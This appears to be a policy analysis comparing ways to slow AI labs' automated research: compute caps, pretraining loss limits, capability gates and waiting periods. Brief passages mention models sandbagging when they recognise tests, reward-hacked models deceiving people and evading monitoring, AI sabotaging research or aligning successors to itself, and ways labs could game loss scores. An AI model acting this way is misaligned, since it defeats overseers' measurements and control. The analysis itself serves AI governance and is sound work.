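Under the 20% cap, capabilities research is back to 660,000 chips once the fleet reaches 3.3 times its original size, which takes about 13 months if the fleet triples every year. After two years, the lab uses 2.7 times as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cap.

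Tripling is a realistic rate. Epoch AI reports that the power used by OpenAI's computing fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing capacity grew faster, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more with the same power. It roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, a lab under the 20% cap would return to its starting point in about ten months. Epoch AI's median estimates for Anthropic imply more than fivefold growth in 2025, though with wide margins of error. Growth could slow, and if the fleet only doubled each year, the same recovery would take almost 21 months.

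As long as the fleet keeps tripling, the cap still leaves the lab's capabilities compute 13 months behind where it would otherwise be. A share cap therefore delays compute by a fixed amount, however many years the cap lasts. A 15% cap would put the same lab about 16 months behind. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, although they were estimating a delay in AI progress, not in compute.

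The AI Futures Project had identified a related weakness in August. A constant share gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather gain that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the systems can help with safety research. It proposed that the government measure AI capabilities and adjust the required shares as those capabilities rise. Just keeping the example lab at 200,000 chips would mean lowering its cap from 20% to 6.7% after one year and to 2.2% after two.

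A fixed cap on computing achieves this without any adjustment. If regulators capped megawatts instead, the limit on computing would still loosen as chips became more efficient. In OpenAI's record, the computing done per megawatt rose by about a third each year.

The two caps also treat competitors differently. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab about one million and SpaceXAI 615,000. A cap of 20% of each lab's computing power would allow OpenAI about 349,000 for capabilities research and SpaceXAI 123,000, which preserves OpenAI's advantage. A fixed cap of 200,000 would let OpenAI use 11% of its fleet and SpaceXAI a third. The largest labs would probably resist a fixed cap, because it would let smaller rivals catch up. Regulators could instead base each lab's limit on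 its past use, but that would reward whichever lab had devoted the most computing power to capabilities research.

With a share cap, a lab also gains from making its fleet look bigger. Other companies' data centres serve some of the leading labs' models, and Epoch AI finds that including or excluding this compute can change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%. If the example lab could add 25% to its declared fleet by counting this compute, its research allowance would rise from 200,000 chips to 250,000 without it buying any more chips.

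A lab can publish a percentage without revealing how much compute it has, but outsiders then have only a very vague idea of the limit. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's compute is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so a 20% share could be anywhere from 200,000 to 510,000.

Limits on individual training runs are closest to existing law. As *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The law uses this threshold to identify powerful models and doesn't forbid anyone from crossing it. As a cap, it would be very low for current fleets. One million H100s running at a third of their rated speed would perform 10^25 operations in a little over four hours.

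A higher limit would have the same flaw, because it would restrict the size of each run but not the number of runs. Epoch AI calculates that one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A lab under a per-run limit could therefore keep looking for better methods at full speed. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that another country could steal them before the lab is next allowed to train a large model.

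The rule would also have to define a training run. A limit that covered only pretraining would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. The European rule counts all the compute used to train a model, which is the better approach for a cap too.

A limit on the compute used in each run makes more sense when combined with a limit on the total. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) recommends a hard cap on all of a company's research compute, with a per-run limit as a backstop in case the company evades the cap. Below the cap, the company would pay a progressive tax that makes each additional block of research compute cost more than the last. The cap is for dangers that could emerge suddenly, such as a misaligned model, and the tax is for social harms that grow more gradually. The cap on the total is the essential part for slowing the research loop, because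 only it firmly limits how many experiments and agents a lab can run.

### Who gives up the compute

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers gain the most compute. This makes the cap easier for a lab to afford, since it can sell the compute its researchers lose. But the lab would need buyers for about two and a half times as much service as before. If it couldn't find them, it would have to cut prices, leave chips idle or give more compute to safety research.

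*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe. In the model, taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking compute from customers instead does not change when new capabilities arrive.

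Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research comes within one percentage point of these results in both cases. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from more safety research, and slowing capability research adds very little.

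That is a serious challenge to a plan that gives 32 of every 46 freed points to customers. But the result depends on the model's assumptions. Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which limits how much delay a research cut can provide. The model also assumes that more compute for safety research reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk. If something else holds up safety researchers, such as a shortage of good ideas or the time people need to check results, extra chips will help less and extra time more.

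Dean and Larsen's approach also creates an overhang, because the chips that serve customers under the cap can go back to research as soon as the cap ends. After one year, the example lab could raise its capabilities compute from 600,000 H100-equivalents to 1.98 million almost at once, limited mainly by its obligations to customers. The AI Futures Project raises this problem for international agreements, where unused research capacity could accumulate for years and lead to very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. A lab could avoid the sharpest increase in research compute by raising the cap in stages.

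## The case for stopping at a measured level of capability

A cap on GPU-hours allows more research whenever a lab makes its software more efficient. A limit on model capability would not loosen in this way, because better methods only bring a lab to the limit sooner. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay in which he also published the pretraining scores of OpenAI's models since 2022.

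*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full the key paragraph, which proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which watch a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Further limits would follow the first.

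A lab would score each checkpoint of a pretraining run on a fixed set of text. If the limit were 0.70, the run would stop when a checkpoint's score fell to 0.70. Outsiders could then ask whether the lab has trained a model that scores below the limit. This is a yes-or-no question, and it is much easier to answer than whether the lab is moving more slowly than it could.

The proposal is still a sketch. Abu-Fadel notes that Pachocki sets no threshold or milestone and names nobody to check compliance (*OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay but did not make the proposal company policy. Pachocki has kept pressing the idea, telling MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist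 Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### How loss works

A language model reads text as tokens and, at each step, gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a 20% chance after "I", then "like" a 50% chance, then "chocolate" a 10% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. A better model that gave "chocolate" a 20% chance would have a lower loss of 1.30.

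Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity was about 4.6, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training, so that a model can't score well by having memorised it. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, sets out which abilities Pachocki associates with each score:

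| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Not yet known; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

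Pachocki regards a modern AI system as mostly a very large predictor, with prompting and reinforcement learning bringing out what the predictor can already do. On this view, loss measures the ability that the rest of the system depends on. This measure also applies "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", because a better training method has the same effect on loss whether an agent or a human researcher finds it.

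Loss also has practical advantages over benchmarks. A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even METR's testers find it hard to keep up. Loss has no maximum score, and a lab can measure it partway through a run, before anyone has trained the model to act as an agent. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which is a bigger problem for benchmarks than for loss, since loss comes from raw predictions.

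However, loss is hard to translate into danger. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what the next window will bring. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the number can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. Loss can also never reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. No one knows how low it can go, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 might be a small or a large part of the reduction that was still possible.

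A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution based on extrapolation, though it may still be reasonable. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not quickly enough to keep up if pretraining advances as fast as it could. He thinks pretraining could see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

### The steep fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A lab would take almost three years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer one.

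With so few models, the ratio depends heavily on how one draws the lines. METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish report on the analysis, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Cotra and Denain also left out OpenAI's newest internal model, which the company hasn't released.

Progress was oddly slow before 2026 and has been oddly fast since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A LessWrong user offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the recent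 fast progress comes largely from a backlog of earlier research, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it or credit it to automated research.

OpenAI's own explanation is similar. In a footnote to his essay, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, provides a rough comparison. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would explain that difference, but not why Anthropic sped up at all.

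Some of the pattern may come from the measurement itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the published scores may not correct for this. That change came long before 2026, so it could have distorted the flat stretch but could hardly have caused the later drop.

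Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own version changed slope when OpenAI's loss did, which is the most puzzling finding. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a 5 December note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for instance to work through a problem over thousands of tokens. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss. OpenAI's models may have relied on such improvements up to 2025 and more on better pretraining since.

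The curve suggests that labs can reach a limit much sooner than they expect. In 2025 a limit of 0.76 would have looked many years away, but OpenAI passed that level in 2026. Labs might easily agree to a limit they expected to bind only in the distant future, then reach it before they had made much progress on the milestone.

### Gains that loss does not register

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit: it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, labs can manipulate it, and a limit could push them towards riskier training.

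His evidence for the first drawback is a set of models that had similar loss but very different scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140. The OpenAI models diverge further. The table takes Kaplan's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them, and applies two invented limits:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | With a loss limit of 0.89 | With an index limit of 140 |
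|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit would have allowed o3, the most capable of the four models by Anthropic's index, and stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the exchange, makes the same criticism of a limit that relies on loss alone.

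Judged roughly against Epoch AI's public index, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier, none of it visible in the loss. The index has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason at length. The public and internal scales aren't interchangeable, but they are close for these models, with Epoch AI scoring o1 at about 143 and o3 at 147.

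Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea, and his limits would include "other measurements". Kaplan's figures are therefore decisive only against a limit on loss alone. They show that Pachocki's limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

Kaplan's concern about riskier training follows from the first drawback. If labs can't improve their models through pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way may learn to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then deceived people and evaded monitoring in situations they had not been trained on.

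How much a limit would increase this risk depends on how much more reinforcement learning the labs could usefully do. They already do a great deal, and they have strong reasons to do more even without a limit. But stopping a large pretraining run would free up many chips and pretraining researchers, and reinforcement learning would be an obvious use for both.

Kaplan's objection also applies to the six-week delay at his own company, Anthropic, which can still do more reinforcement learning on its existing models. The delay is short, and some of the reinforcement learning staff have moved to safety work, so the effect may be small. A limit that lasted a year or two would give labs much more time to switch.

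### Why two labs' scores can't be compared

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside OpenAI's, but readers can't tell from them which lab is ahead. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

The units differ because labs split text into tokens differently. The model that scored 1.54 on "I really like chocolate" treated "chocolate" as one token, but a second lab's system might split it into "choc" and "olate". If the second model gives "choc" the same 10% chance, and then gives "olate" a nearly 100% chance of coming next, both models have a total loss of 4.61 on the sentence. But the second lab divides this total by four tokens instead of three and reports a loss of 1.15.

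This is a practical problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim. A common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. Several OpenAI employees replied that labs could easily adjust for this, and dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens does remove the difference. Davidmanheim objects that a fair proposal wouldn't leave a rival to explain why an adjustment is needed.

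The arithmetic does not correct for the other difference, that each lab tests on its own private code. If one company's code is repetitive and heavily commented and another's is terse and full of unusual tools, the same model would score better on the first because it is easier to predict. No outsider can estimate the size of this effect without seeing both codebases.

A shared test set would solve this problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Every lab would use the same text, and the third party would measure loss per character. It would have to keep the text private and replace it from time to time, because text that leaked onto the internet could end up in training data.

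If the test leaked, a lab that trained on it would lower its loss and reach the stopping point sooner, whereas seeing an ordinary benchmark's answers in advance improves a lab's standing. The lab would therefore have reason to keep the test out of its training data. But it would also have reason to find out what the test contained, so that it could make its model do badly specifically on that text.

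The choice of text would still favour some labs. If the set were mostly code, a lab that specialised in code would reach the limit before a rival whose equally capable model was trained on more biology. A mixture of code, mathematics, scientific papers and ordinary prose would reduce this advantage. The labs would probably argue over the proportions, but everyone could see what they were.

### How a lab could raise its score

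A lab under a loss limit benefits from making its model look worse than it is. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a lab could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to the first Z in the test, so its loss would be infinite.

A less obvious manipulation would be enough. Suppose a model would have an average loss of 0.70 without tampering, and one kind of bracket makes up 0.5% of the test. If the lab makes the model always assign that bracket a probability of one in a billion, the loss on each appearance is 20.7 instead of about 0.7, and the average rises to 0.80. The model would then appear to be back at the level where OpenAI first saw transformative abilities, and the lab could teach it to use the bracket again in a later stage of training.

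Auditors could find a trick like this by examining which tokens contributed most to the loss. Larsen and colleagues also propose that auditors read the training code and datasets, then briefly train the model further to see whether hidden ability comes back. They expect that auditors would notice blatant cheating and that labs could then tighten the standard.

Changes to training that have a legitimate purpose are harder to judge. A lab might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill gaps in the middle of a text. Either could be a better way to build a model and still worsen its score on plain next-token prediction. The auditors would have to decide whether the lab made the change to build a better model or to get around the limit, and it might have done so for both reasons.

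Critics of the proposal disagree about how serious this weakness is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a lab could easily worsen its loss while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

### Limits on an index, and Kaplan's alternative

A capabilities index is the obvious alternative, because it measures the finished model and so includes what reinforcement learning has added. Epoch AI's index uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks.

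But index scores can also be hard to compare. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the public index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. If labs agreed to stop at 160 but each used its own index, they would stop at different levels of capability. They would need a shared set of benchmarks, which is harder to maintain than a shared set of text because someone has to keep writing harder problems as models solve the old ones.

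Labs can manipulate their scores on an index in either direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look better than it is. Under a limit, they would have an incentive to make it look worse. A lab could give the model less time to think during the test, or leave out the tools it normally uses. The model might also underperform if it recognised the test, even if nobody at the lab had asked it to. A common limit would have to specify how much computing power and which tools each model gets during the test.

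A lab can check loss during pretraining and stop before the stronger model exists, but it gets a full index score only after further training. By then, it has a model that it may want to use and that someone could steal. An index limit is therefore better suited to restricting what a lab does with a model than to preventing the lab from making it.

Loss and index scores have each missed a different period of progress. From 2023 to 2025, the loss of OpenAI's models barely moved while the indexes climbed. In 2026, their loss fell steeply while the indexes kept rising at their old rate. If both measures capture something real, labs should stop at whichever limit they reach first. In the table of OpenAI models, that rule would allow only GPT-4o. It would stop o3, but also models that a single well-chosen limit might have allowed.

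Kaplan proposes a similar approach with a wider set of measures. According to oaoage, he wants labs to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Oaoage also reports that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan mentions outside checks, including resident evaluators and independent testers, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter labs from manipulating the measurements. The Rupture Brief finds outside checks missing from Pachocki's essay and from another by OpenAI's leaders.

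The speed-up of research is the measure closest to what worries both men. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a lab could be far from any limit on loss while agents run most of its research. But the speed-up is the hardest of the three to measure. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate the company's acceleration, and Google's statements on the subject are hard to reconcile. Unlike a limit on loss, which could be a number, a limit on the speed-up would have to rest on judgement, at least for now.

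### A standard that needs a referee

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project concluded in an assessment published on 2 December that a loss limit would be worth adopting but incomplete. They assessed a simple version, in which labs train no model with lower loss for at least the next few months. Two of them, Larsen and Lifland, advocate capping research compute and prefer that approach, but they would support the loss limit much as it stands if a reasonable third party adjudicated it.

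Their greatest doubt is about existing models. They think it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably go on to build smarter systems despite the limit. They also want labs to restrict research on pretraining methods, because a lab barred from training a better model can still discover how to train one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports the same concern from Anthropic.

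Larsen and colleagues don't see either point as a reason to reject the limit. A rule that covers only pretraining still slows pretraining, and labs could add to it later. Labs might adopt the easy rule and then feel they have done enough, but Larsen and colleagues think it more likely that a first working standard would make the next one easier to agree on.

The referee would hold the shared test set, score the checkpoints, read the training code and look for hidden ability. These checks would establish the score of any model the lab hands over, but not whether the lab has kept another one back. The referee would also have to decide when the labs had reached the milestone and could continue.

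That last decision may be the most difficult. Stein-Perlman argues that even if it is safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki himself expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less and less well as loss approaches 0.70, so the referee's checks would be getting less reliable just as the labs reached the stopping point.

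## The case for holding each new model back from research

The research loop closes only when a new model starts helping to build its successor, so a lab can slow the loop by holding each new model back from research while older models carry on. It can set a gate, which is a condition the model must meet first, or a fixed waiting period. Neither rule limits compute, and both can let the lab sell the model in the meantime.

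Holding a model back also addresses one of the main fears about automated research, that a model with hidden faults could pass them on to the next model. According to the AI Futures Project, one advantage of such rules is that they delay when an AI system could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

### What the labs' own gates require

The labs' safety frameworks already contain gates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a feature that many of them share, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before suitable safeguards are in place. For AI that speeds up AI research, three leading labs have set quite different rules:

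| | Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 text) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI roughly doubles the pace of progress, whether Anthropic observes this or expects it | "High": the model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress runs well above historical rates, or AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
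| Who decides | Executives, the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal councils |
| What follows | Risk reports and a safety roadmap | Tighter security at "High" | Tighter security and a written safety case |
| Must the lab stop? | Only if its leaders judge that it leads the race and that the danger is material | At "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards | Not automatically |

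OpenAI's lower threshold is based on how much help each researcher gets, while Anthropic's and Google's are based on how fast AI is improving. A lab could pass OpenAI's lower threshold long before the others, because excellent help with coding doesn't speed up the people who choose and judge the experiments. Google's October finding of no significant acceleration matters because the opposite finding would have required Google to tighten its safeguards.

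Of the three labs, only OpenAI has a framework that ties a fixed threshold to a halt, but the threshold is very high. The framework's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new generation of models in four weeks, and the pace must last for several months. A lab that relied on this measure might train three or more generations before it had to stop. OpenAI could stop sooner if it recognised that it had built a superhuman researcher, but recognising this would take more judgement.

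### From a promised pause to a disclosed threshold

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought proposed a gate based on the speed of research. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, he set the danger level at AI that makes a lab's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means gains from better methods, not from more chips. At that speed, a lab that had been halving the compute needed to train a given model every 12 months would halve it every four, an eightfold reduction in one year. Davidson thought a threefold speedup would probably require AI that could automate more than 75% of AI research tasks.

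He wanted labs to act before the pace of progress tripled, because it might rise much further soon afterward. His warning sign was a doubling of the pace, meaning three years of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. If AI was very likely the cause, one year of progress in six months would be enough. Labs would measure their pace every two months. They would also test whether a new model could do AI research tasks on its own, in case the pace jumped straight from normal to triple.

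Davidson proposed that a lab that saw either sign should pause unless it already had strong protections. These included security that could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government, monitoring good enough to stop a model from corrupting its successor, and an outside body that had to approve any decision to speed up. He also proposed a speed limit, which a lab could exceed if keeping to it would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor get ahead.

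In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to stop developing models when safety fell behind, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned article that criticises the change, dates the new policy to 24 February. It reports that Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders decided both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the danger had become material.

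Under this rule, a lab in second place would never have to pause, however dangerous its models were. The leading labs are only months apart and see little of each other's unreleased models, so every one of them could sincerely believe it was second.

Anthropic had two reasons for the change, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. First, if Anthropic stopped alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The second problem is serious for anyone who wants proof, because outsiders depend on the lab to announce that it has reached a threshold, and these consequences make it less likely to do so.

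The new version relies more on disclosure and internal approval. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the policy's most meaningful commitments are the regular risk reports, the safety roadmap and the points at which a large advance in capability can be vetoed by senior executives, the board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic can change any of this at any time, so Mowshowitz concludes that the policy mostly depends on trust in Anthropic.

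Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of a doubling.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop its research, and the research continued. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining and a short waiting period for new models. He presented these as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants, not as requirements of the threshold.

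Davidson's rule would probably have been stricter. It would have required a pause after a doubling that AI had plausibly caused, unless the protections were in place. But the two thresholds differ, since Davidson counted only software progress and compared it with 2020–23, whereas METR's estimate used a later baseline and covered only well-specified tasks.

The disclosure fits Anthropic's argument that lighter consequences make a lab more willing to admit how far it has progressed. It also shows the drawback of lighter consequences, since a lab reached its own threshold for automated research, said so in a legal document, and remained free to choose what to do about it.

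Amodei's principles for legislation would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but expects its use to involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

The AI Futures Project had suggested limiting each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors with the access of an employee. The group considers this the best kind of rule if assessors apply it well, because a lab could continue at full speed whenever that was safe. But it also expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates. A waiting period avoids this problem because everyone can agree on whether 14 days have passed.

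### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Anthropic is trialling a waiting period for every model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment not to use such a model for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Anthropic may still use the model for safety work during this time, once it has approved the model for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

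Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait. He notes that AI has helped build AI for years, for instance by writing code that filters training data. He thinks it may soon be capable of full recursive self-improvement, which he believes no company should attempt. The law therefore needs to draw a line somewhere between the two. He proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

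A waiting period also fits Amodei's wider position. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. With a waiting period, research continues, but the lab has to do some of it with slightly older models.

### What a wait costs

A 14-day wait delays research by much less than 14 days because the lab keeps using the older model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.3 times as fast as the old one does. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does work that would have taken about 10.8 days (14 ÷ 1.3) with the new one. The wait therefore delays the lab's research, and its next model, by about 3.2 days.

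In general, if the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research r times as fast, the delay is:

delay = w × (1 − 1/r)

| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.3 times | 3.2 days | 13.8 days | 20.8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

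The formula uses the speed-up of research as a whole, which is usually much smaller than the speed-up of coding. Holding back even an impressive new model may therefore delay a lab's research by only a few days.

The wait matters more when new models arrive more often. A delay of 3.2 days adds less than 2% to the time needed to build the next model if that would otherwise take six months, but almost 11% if it would take one month.

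In the extreme case that worries Amodei, the effect is much larger. If each new model could build a better successor in a single day, a lab with no wait could go through 14 generations in two weeks. With a 14-day wait, the lab would have to do all its research in those two weeks with models that had finished training before they began. Amodei has this case in mind when he describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

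Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the lab has to wait again for each new model. It is still short because the models that do the research in the meantime are only slightly behind the new ones.

Lifland used the same group's model and looked at two earlier milestones:

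| Limit | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. On these estimates, a two-week wait kept up for years would slow Anthropic far more than a single six-week delay. But both sets of results come from one model of AI progress, so their similarity is little evidence that the model is right.

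These delays are all far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by pacing. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading the new commitment, with its 14-day delay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Holding each one back from research for 14 days would add up to 84 days of waiting. If each generation made research 1.3 times as fast, the lab would lose only about 19 days. Even if each generation doubled the speed, it would lose 42 days.

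A lab could lose even less by using the two weeks for safety tests it would have run anyway, or for research that needs people more than agents. If Anthropic already tests each model for two weeks before staff use it for research, the new rule will not delay its research any further. The rule would still stop the company from cutting those tests short when a rival was catching up, which could matter more than the few days in the table.

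### Longer lags and their effects

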